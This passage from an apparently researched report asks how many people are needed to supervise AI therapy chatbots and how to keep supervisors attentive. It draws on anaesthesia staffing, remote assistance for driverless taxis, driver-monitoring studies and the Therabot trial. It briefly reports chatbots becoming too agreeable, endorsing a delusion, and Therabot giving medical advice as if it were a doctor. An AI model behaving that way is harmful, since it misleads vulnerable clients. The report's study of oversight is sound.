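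The table also assumes that the supervisor always knows immediately who needs her. If she has to spot the danger herself, her reading speed limits her first. Suppose the client and chatbot in each session together produce 100 words a minute, and she reads 250. She can then keep up with two and a half conversations, with no time to think or type. With ten sessions, she would read at most a quarter of the text and miss most harmful replies because she never saw them.

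### Why demands come together

Problems often occur in several sessions at once, because all the sessions on a platform usually run the same model. If an update makes the chatbot too ready to agree with people, every client who voices a dark thought may get a bad reply. Suppose the update means that each session needs the supervisor 20% of the time instead of 2%. With twenty sessions, two or more would then need her at once 93% of the time. With four sessions, that figure would rise from 0.2% to 18%. Giving each supervisor fewer sessions helps, but a clinic also needs a way to switch the chatbot off in every session, because hardly any clinic could employ enough people to handle them all failing together.

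A timetable can also make many people need supervision at once. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) studied a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They identified the minutes when an anaesthesiologist had to be with a patient, such as when the patient was going under, waking up or dangerously low on oxygen. If each anaesthesiologist had covered two rooms, there would have been too few to attend to all these patients for at least five minutes on 35% of days. Demand peaked before 8 a.m., when the day's first operations all began.

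Therapy sessions that start on the hour also end together, and some clients leave the most serious subject until the end. A clinic could reduce the overlap by staggering start times, as Epstein and Dexter suggest for operations. Staggering would not help with crises that arise at random, which probably make up a larger share of a therapist's interventions than of an anaesthesiologist's. In the Philadelphia records, emergencies such as low oxygen accounted for about 15% of the critical minutes, and the rest came from steps that staff could largely plan for.

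Abouleish and Stead, two anaesthesiologists who replied to the study, objected that in practice an operation sometimes waits until the anaesthesiologist is free, and that colleagues cover for one another. The calculation had already accounted for cover by allowing any anaesthesiologist to help in any room. Their point about waiting is fair, because a delay before the anaesthetic begins usually harms nobody. But if a chatbot's reply is held back until a supervisor is free, a client who has just typed that she wants to die gets no response in the meantime.

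In theory, colleagues who can cover for one another greatly reduce the chance that a client has to wait. Suppose five therapists each supervise four sessions. If they help only their own clients, the chance that at least one therapist is needed by two or more clients at a given moment is 1.2%. If any of the five can help any of the twenty clients, a client has to wait only when six or more need help at once, and the chance of that is about two in a million. After the faulty update, however, it would be about 20%. Epstein and Dexter also describe a French simulation in which adding one spare anaesthesiologist, who had no operations of their own, greatly reduced the risk.

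But the colleague who steps in doesn't know the client. In surgery, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* pooled 14 studies of operations in which one anaesthetist handed over to another. The combined risk of death or complications in hospital was 44% higher with a handover, possibly because information got lost. All but one of the studies were retrospective, and long operations are riskier and more likely to outlast a shift, so the handover may have caused only part of the increase.

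A therapist who returns to her own client after ten minutes elsewhere has a milder version of the same problem. At the speeds assumed above, half an hour of conversation is 3,000 words and takes twelve minutes to read. If she skimmed the last few exchanges in one minute, she might catch an open threat of suicide, but she would probably not notice that the chatbot has been agreeing with a delusion since the session began.

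### What driverless taxis can and cannot show

Companies that run driverless taxis have far fewer supervisors than vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so the agents had at most about a minute and three-quarters per ride on average.

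Human Progress concludes from these figures that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input (*As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, 2026). That may well be true, but the ratio alone doesn't establish it. If an agent needed 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or nearly three for every car in the fleet. How often the cars ask for help would settle the matter, but all seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

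The companies' replies to the senator explain how so few people can be enough. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, and no agent has to watch it the rest of the time. A suitably trained agent answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. The car keeps driving while it waits, resolves most requests itself before anyone replies, and can reject the agent's advice.

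The vehicles can also wait safely for a human. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if no human responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026). Zoox monitors its agents' workload and offers fewer taxis when it gets too high.

Markey's office doubts that a car can always reach a safe stop without help. It also points to a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. An agent who answers in seconds with little context can be wrong, and the machine may act on the answer.

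Chatbots are harder to supervise this way, so a ratio of one to 43 doesn't show how many clients a therapist can cover. A car's software often detects when it can't interpret a situation, but a chatbot that has misread a client usually carries on. A chatbot may also make things worse if it stops replying to someone in despair, whereas a car can pull over. And a therapist may need to read half an hour of conversation to judge the situation, while an agent can often judge an obstacle from a camera image.

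Zoox's practice of limiting the service when staff are busy would transfer to chatbots much better. A clinic could refuse to open another chatbot session while its therapists are all busy, and a companion-chatbot operator could do the same with new conversations. The limit would adjust to how much help people need. A fixed number is easier to check but can go out of date. Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars and have since loosened the rule.

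### Reviewing crises on a large chatbot

China's draft takeover duty and California's AB 1988 would have brought a human into companion-chatbot conversations during a crisis. The number of people needed for this depends on how many users are in crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). Platformer reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

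OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer total of more than 900 million weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them show such signs each week. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and the share could be quite different on an app that people use mainly for company.

Reviewing a million flagged users a week, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours. That would require about 4,200 full-time reviewers working 40 hours a week.

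| Flagged users per week | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers | Average number working at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 167,000 | 4,200 | 990 |
| 1.2 million | 200,000 | 5,000 | 1,190 |
| 1.35 million | 225,000 | 5,600 | 1,340 |

These figures are minimums because they assume one review per user per week, reviewers who are never idle, ill or in training, and work spread evenly over day and night. Users in any one country will be most active at certain hours. Ten minutes may be enough to read a conversation and decide what to do, but a reviewer who takes over and talks with the user will need longer. If each review took forty minutes, a million users would require nearly 17,000 full-time staff.

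A small operator would need fewer people but would use them less efficiently. An app with 1,000 flagged users a week has enough work for about four full-time reviewers, or one person on duty around the clock on average. With only one person on duty, users would often have to wait. Keeping two or three on duty day and night takes between eight and thirteen full-time staff, two or three times as many as the work itself requires. Small apps could avoid some of this extra staffing by sharing a review service, but the reviewers would know each product less well.

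OpenAI already has people review some of these conversations, on a much smaller scale. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative for the company to alert. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, a "small team of specially trained people" reviews the case before any alert goes out. A small team can manage this partly because the feature covers only adults who have opted in. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which may be soon enough for a friend to check in that evening but is too slow to correct the chatbot's next reply.

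### What better filtering would change

The estimate of 4,200 reviewers leaves out false alarms. Real software would also flag people who are writing a novel or quoting a song. The next table assumes that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users are at risk, that the filter finds 90% of them, and that reviewers spend ten minutes on every flagged user.

| Other users flagged by mistake | Total flagged per week | Flags that are right | Full-time reviewers |
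| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.2 million | 12% | 42,500 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 million | 57% | 8,800 |
| 0.01% | 1.3 million | 93% | 5,400 |

Cutting mistaken flags from 1% to 0.1% of other users reduces the number of reviewers needed by nearly 34,000. The next tenfold improvement reduces it by only about 3,400, because by then most of the flagged users really are at risk. Even a filter with no false alarms would require about 5,100 reviewers. If reviewers could dismiss an obvious false alarm in two minutes instead of ten, the figure in the top row would fall to about 12,500, and the first improvement would make less difference.

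To manage with far fewer than 5,000 full-time reviewers, an operator would have to use software to select which people at risk need a human immediately, and leave the others with the chatbot and a helpline number. If one in twenty needed a human immediately, about 250 reviewers could handle them. But clinicians often disagree about who is most urgent, and anyone the software ranked as less urgent would get no human reviewer.

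An operator can also reduce the workload by setting the filter to flag fewer conversations, but it will then miss more people in danger. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a better filter, since both shorten the queue. A law that sets a ratio of reviewers to flagged conversations therefore gives operators a reason to flag less, unless it also requires the software to find a set share of real crises.

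## Keeping a supervisor attentive: evidence from driving

A therapist who supervises only one session can still stop following it. Far more drivers face the same problem when they use partial automation, because they must watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that people have driven a billion miles in five years with BlueCruise, which lets them take their hands off the wheel. No other rule requiring a human to watch a machine has been tested on such a large scale, but driving mainly tests live watching, so it is less relevant to a therapist who is talking with the client.

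### How a car checks its driver

Driver monitoring systems infer attention from behaviour that usually goes with it. Older systems use a torque sensor, which measures whether the driver is putting any turning force on the steering wheel. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Both can be wrong. A driver can hold the wheel while daydreaming, or hold it too still for the sensor to register, and a driver who faces the road may be thinking about work. The camera is still the better measure, because someone who isn't looking at the road has little chance of seeing a stopped car.

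When a driver fails the check, the car gives a reminder, then stronger warnings if the driver doesn't respond. The table compares Tesla's system, which Mueller, Gershon and colleagues describe in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), with Ford's, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The NTSB investigates serious transport accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

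| Stage | 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot (torque sensor) | 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise (camera) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Too little steering input, for a time that varies | Eyes off the road for 5 seconds |
| Reminder | Silent message and flashing light on the central screen | Message and chime (no chime for the first 3 seconds if the driver is looking at the instrument panel) |
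| Alarm | Tones, usually after about 15 seconds | Continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel |
| Last resort | The car slows down, and Autopilot stays off for the rest of the trip | The car brakes to about 6 mph or stops |

Manufacturers start with gentle warnings to avoid annoying or startling the driver. They add sound because a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a silent message. A lockout, which bars the driver from using the system again on that trip, gives people who ignore the warnings a reason to respond.

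A clinic could copy most of this sequence. Software could remind a therapist who has stopped scrolling, then sound a tone, then pause the chatbot, though pausing it would leave the client without a reply.

### How drivers adapted over a month

In September 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two studies of driver behaviour. The researchers followed the same drivers for four weeks, long enough to see them adapt, though the cars are now old and manufacturers have since changed their software.

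For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) had 29 volunteers near Boston drive a 2017 Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. The volunteers drove in three groups between 2016 and 2019, because Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study. The researchers used video of highway driving to measure how often drivers were eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that occupied their hands and eyes.

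| Group | Distracted while driving unassisted, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Distracted while using Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (before the updates) | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% |
| B (after the first update) | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% |
| C (after both updates) | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises both studies and reports that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist on. This was true of groups A and B only in the second fortnight. At first they were less distracted with the system on, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it.

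The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the second two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes, so one long distraction, such as eating a snack, could noticeably change the result. Group C used it for nearly 26 hours over the month, so its figure of about a third is much more reliable.

Group C also had the strongest warnings, because the second update added colours and tones that grew more urgent. But the researchers had recruited group C from people who drove more on highways, and had trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits than on its limits. These differences mean the comparison can't show that stronger warnings made people less attentive.

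Even trained observers can misjudge attention from video. Group A had been in an earlier study, and according to a note added to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the institute later found errors in how its team had coded the Volvo footage and had to recode all of it.

### Learning to satisfy the monitor

In the second study, Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 escalated beyond the silent reminder, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

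From the first week to the fourth, reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. This suggests that the drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before getting a reminder, and how to respond before the warnings escalated. Both figures should have fallen if the drivers had become more attentive, or risen if they had simply become careless.

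Their behaviour around the reminders fits this explanation. The researchers examined each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of that time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share they spent looking away from the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on things unrelated to driving. Once a warning ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than they had at first.

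The reminder itself could distract drivers. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a reminder but only 56% of the time during it, mostly because they looked at the central screen, where Tesla displayed the message. About half of the reminders were also unnecessary by the system's own standard, because the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

It isn't clear whether the drivers were more or less safe by the end of the month, because the study measured behaviour only around warnings and did not measure crash risk. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could be an improvement. But as IIHS points out, lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The evidence is also limited because one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, and the video was too poor to show where drivers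 were looking in about a third of the reminders that did not escalate.

The equivalent of a torque sensor for a therapist would be a box that appears every few minutes with the question "Are you still there?" Therapists would soon learn to click it without reading the conversation, and each click would take their eyes off the client's words. A better check would require something only a person following the session could supply, such as a short note on what the client just said. That would still interrupt the therapist's reading, so it would have to be rare or come during a natural pause.

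### Designs that keep people involved

A car can also keep its driver attentive by leaving the driver something to do. With cooperative steering, drivers can adjust the car's position within the lane while the system stays on. In other designs, any adjustment stops the automatic steering, and the driver may have to switch it back on.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Ford and Nissan owners had cooperative steering, while Tesla and General Motors owners did not. Respondents watched videos of a car passing a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. Compared with the other owners, those with cooperative steering were 40% less likely to say they would stay hands-free, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving.

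Most owners of each kind believed their car allowed shared steering, so the difference apparently came from habit rather than from knowing how the system worked. Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time. But the survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did, and Ford and Tesla buyers may differ in ways unrelated to steering.

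Research that the NTSB cites offers another possible explanation. When a driver and a system share the steering, the car holds the centre of the lane less precisely. The driver can feel this, which discourages relying too much on the system. The NTSB also cites a study in which people did more things unrelated to driving when they used a newer system that could steer for longer without a break than when they used an older one from the same manufacturer. A more reliable machine can therefore make its supervisor less attentive, and a better chatbot could have the same effect on the therapist supervising it.

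The evidence on cooperative steering supports software that lets a therapist add a sentence to the conversation without ending the exercise. If every remark stopped the chatbot and made the client start again, a therapist would have a good reason to leave a doubtful reply uncorrected.

Penalties may help with the few people who ignore milder warnings. In the Tesla study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although most came from the same driver. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on, so a slowdown alone might not have been enough. Mueller and colleagues suggest warnings could come sooner and escalate faster for drivers who are repeatedly inattentive, but they have not tested this.

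Manufacturers also say they design their systems to keep drivers engaged. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that, for this reason, its updates let drivers steer more before the automatic steering became inactive. The same updates kept the automatic steering on through more curves and past more exits, which left drivers with less to do. Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two changes.

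Camera systems warn drivers based on where they are looking, which makes it harder to stop the warnings with a habitual movement of the hands. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone, a view it reached while investigating two fatal crashes that the camera did not prevent.

### What Ford's camera missed

On the night of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Mustang Mach-E in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio with the hands-free driving system BlueCruise on. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane. The driver of a car ahead of him saw it in time to change lanes, but he hit it at 74.7 mph without braking or steering, killing the Honda's driver.

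The NTSB used the car's own records to establish where he was looking.

| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
| --- | --- |
| 29 seconds | Warning, after he had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds |
| 8 seconds | Second warning, for the same reason |
| 5.0 to 3.6 seconds | Looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 seconds | Looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 seconds | Looks at the central screen |
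| 1.6 to 1.2 seconds | Looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 seconds | Looks at the central screen |
| 0.2 seconds to impact | Looks at the road |

In the last five seconds, the car travelled about 550 feet and the driver looked at the road for a total of one second. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and he later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. The system was counting how long he looked away without a break, and every glance at the road restarted the count. None of those glances was long enough for him to recognise that the Honda wasn't moving.

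The car was also unlikely to brake for the Honda. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges would cause too many false alarms. The owner's manual lists other limits but not this one. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to respond reliably in such conditions either. The driver was therefore the main safeguard, but he may not have known that the car was unlikely to brake. A therapist would be in a similar position if a vendor knew that its chatbot often missed hints of suicide and didn't tell the clinic.

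In the second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, a 23-year-old woman was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Two cars had stopped in her lane, and she hit them without braking. Both of their drivers died. She had been drinking, and Ford's camera system was not designed to detect impairment. It gave one warning 26 seconds before the crash, then recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A still image from those seconds shows her holding a rectangular object, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. When investigators tested the same model of car, the camera could not tell a person looking at the road from one looking at an object in the same line of sight.

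In San Antonio, the system measured the right thing but reset its count too easily. The equivalent in a chat window would be software that treats one scroll as proof that a therapist has read ten messages. In Philadelphia, the system could not detect what the driver was looking at. An eye tracker on a therapist's screen could show that they were looking at the conversation, but not whether they were taking any of it in.

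The NTSB recommended that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The systems should warn drivers when short glances away add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time warnings to minimize how long drivers look away. The board made the same three recommendations to Ford. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines for systems designed to keep drivers involved, because instructions and warnings have had limited effect.

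In response, Ford told the car site CarPro that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about the design. BlueCruise allows cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it as intended just before the crash.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

The BlueCruise drivers were on private trips, and one of them was drunk, but a fatal crash has also happened with someone paid to watch. In March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel whose job was to monitor it and take over if necessary. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

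The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the operator heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before impact, too late to stop the car.

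The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The courts held the operator, but not Uber, criminally responsible.

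The Uber crash shows that training, a salary and a camera were not enough to keep the operator watching. A single crash can't show how often paid supervisors stop watching, and most of Uber's test drives ended safely. But the operator had driven the same route many times without trouble, and the vigilance decrement and complacency are most likely under those conditions. A therapist who silently watches the same chatbot exercise for the fiftieth time is in a similar position.

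After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and added a system that detected inattention as it happened. Immediate feedback of this kind would probably cost a clinic less, since a second therapist in every session would double the cost of supervision.

### How long it takes to step in

An attentive supervisor still has to act in time. In driving research, takeover time is the delay between a warning or the appearance of a hazard and the driver's first action. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly twenty.

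At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car covers about 300 feet in 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

Many of these experiments tested more advanced automation, in which the car signals the driver to take over. Partial automation may give no signal, as in San Antonio, where the car had not identified the Honda as a hazard. The driver then has to notice the problem before the delay begins. A chatbot that misreads a client is more like the case with no signal.

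Takeover time also ends with the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedal, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation. A therapist could post "Let's pause there" within seconds, but would need longer to work out what the chatbot had got wrong and how the client had understood it. How much longer is unknown, because no comparable body of research exists for therapists.

The average response time is a poor guide for setting a time limit. If half of the supervisors respond within three seconds and the rest take up to twenty, a three-second limit will fail half of the time. In these studies, the conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers. A clinic that times its therapists should look at its slowest responses and at what those therapists were doing when the alarm sounded. The benefit of previous practice suggests that regular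 rehearsals would make therapists respond faster, though the driving experiments tested only short-term effects.

### Whether the cars crash less

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have compared cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't. HLDI used insurance claims for Nissan Rogues and for BMW and Mini models. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Neither Nissan's nor BMW's partial automation brought a further reduction.

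Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, then examined police reports from 17 states, comparing only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. Nissan's partial automation at first appeared to help. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with warnings and emergency braking hit the car in front 49% less often on fast roads, and those that also had partial automation did so 62% less often.

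Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where few people would have the system on. The cars with partial automation had the same advantage there, so something else probably caused it. Headlights are one possible cause, since Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better ones and the difference in crashes was largest in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on how often cars left their lane.

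These comparisons have large gaps. The data show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on during the crash. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. Steady automatic driving might also prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers cause others, and these effects could cancel out in the results.

The studies also don't compare monitored drivers with unmonitored ones, so they can't show how many crashes a watching driver prevents. A study that compared clinics with and without a supervised chatbot would have the same weakness. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would have to vary the supervision and keep the chatbot the same.

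Other research supports this. Cicchino describes a study of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, which uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. The study found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without the system. But another study found less hard braking when Super Cruise was on than when people drove manually in similar conditions. This could mean that the system avoids some dangerous situations, but hard braking is only a rough substitute for crashes.

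Tesla's published figures appear to show far fewer crashes with its systems on, but people use these systems mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Cicchino cites an analysis that adjusted for this and found a smaller difference between crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. In June 2026, the office of Senator Markey (2026), a critic of the industry, wrote to NHTSA about a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla had used misleading and incomplete statistics to promote its newer system, Full Self-Driving.

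Better safety figures would require more complete crash reporting. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes that involve partial automation, but they can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterward, when the NTSB called. The board concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes. Without a reliable count, Ford's billion miles of BlueCruise use can't establish how safe the system is.

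### Recalls, rules and ratings in late 2026

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA mostly acts after problems appear, by investigating possible defects and seeking recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update with more prominent warnings. In April 2024, after more crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether it had worked.

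The agency also began to investigate BlueCruise that month. It would again examine whether the system kept drivers attentive, according to CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise*. In January 2025, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage required before it can seek a recall. The analysis covered 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. NHTSA listed four crashes and three deaths when it opened the analysis.

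An investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving has reached the same stage. Despite its name, the system is only partially automated, and the driver has to supervise it. The investigation covers more than 3 million cars and examines how the system detects poor visibility and warns drivers about it, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA raised a different concern, that a function might encourage drowsy drivers to switch on Full Self-Driving even though the system needs an attentive driver at all times. A clinic could make the same mistake if it let tired therapists hand more of a session to the chatbot, because they would have more of the chatbot's work to supervise when they were less able to pay attention.

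Other countries set requirements before a car goes on sale. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, governs partial automation in the European Union and other countries that apply it. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give escalating warnings and respond safely if the driver doesn't react. Manufacturers must also have a way to disable the system for drivers who are repeatedly or persistently disengaged. Later amendments allow these systems to do more. A separate EU rule has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not they have partial automation.

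Euro NCAP, an independent European programme that rates car safety, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. According to the NTSB, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds, compared with 5 in the BlueCruise cars. It must also respond when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and the count resets only if the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would probably have exceeded this limit, although the records don't rule out a look at the road long enough to reset the count. They also don't show whether another warning would have made him see the Honda.

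In March 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation systems on factors including monitoring, warnings, emergency procedures and cooperative steering. Of the first 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. But its main safety awards do not depend on these ratings. The 2026 criteria in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, so a car with poor attention safeguards could still win the highest award. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to improve these safeguards than if the award required it.

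Euro NCAP's method of counting would be the easiest part of these schemes to adapt for therapy software. A rule could require the software to add up a therapist's absences over the whole session and reset the count only after the therapist had spent long enough on the conversation to catch up. The time needed to reset the count should grow with the length of the absence, because a therapist has to read everything they missed, while a driver can take in a clear road in about two seconds. No research yet shows what the limits should be.

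## What live supervision has done in AI therapy and crisis chats

Some researchers have supervised therapy chatbots while people used them and reported how often the supervisors stepped in. The best-known case is Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that writes its own replies instead of choosing them from a script.

### The Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reported the first randomised trial of a generative chatbot as a treatment for mental illness. The researchers used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot on their phones, with a daily prompt to start a conversation, and they could keep using it for another four. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

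Over the first four weeks, scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's independent review of the trial. Researchers generally regard a five-point drop as clinically meaningful. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns, but only for the treated group. People on the waiting list improved too, so about two-fifths of the fall in depression scores might have happened without the chatbot.

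Participants agreed in advance that staff would read their conversations. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads the project, said in "Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?" (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, that he monitored every exchange himself for the first half of the trial, alongside colleagues. He usually read messages within about an hour and didn't sleep much.

Jacobson and National Elf Service both describe staff in the trial reading Therabot's messages after it had sent them. The trial therefore tested review soon after delivery, and staff could correct a bad reply but not stop it. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reported that a human reviewed each message before the user received it, which appears to be a mistake.

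Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. They had not expected it to give medical advice. Several participants described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection and asked how to treat it, and Therabot answered as if it were a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice fairly reasonable, but staff contacted those people and told them to see a physician.

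Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 altogether. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff made about one correction for every 2,100 replies. The true rate of bad replies may be higher, because staff could address several in one contact and nobody measured how many they missed. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Some participants still had crises, and a clinic that accepted everyone would probably see more.

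The trial compared monitored use of Therabot with no chatbot, so it can't show what the monitoring added. The 28 interventions reached at most 28 of the 106 users, so they are unlikely to explain most of the improvement in symptoms. But some users may have tried harder because they knew a clinician was reading. The trial also can't show whether the interventions prevented a suicide or other serious harm.

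Researchers could isolate the effect of monitoring fairly safely by giving two groups the same chatbot. Staff would respond to automatic alerts in both groups but read the remaining messages in only one. Comparing the groups would show how much reading every message adds to a good alert system.

Jacobson expects to supervise less closely once Therabot is in ordinary use, with software flagging the messages a human should see. In July 2026, Dartmouth said Therabot was still in beta testing and further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, have founded a company to bring it to market.

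### What other trials recorded

Most trials of therapy chatbots had less supervision than this. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots and found that most reported no human monitoring while people were using them. Only two described a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was. One of the two, a trial of a generative version of the chatbot Woebot, recorded no serious harm and four undesired replies, including one that endorsed being hungover. In most of the other studies, researchers may have reported no harm only because they didn't look for it.

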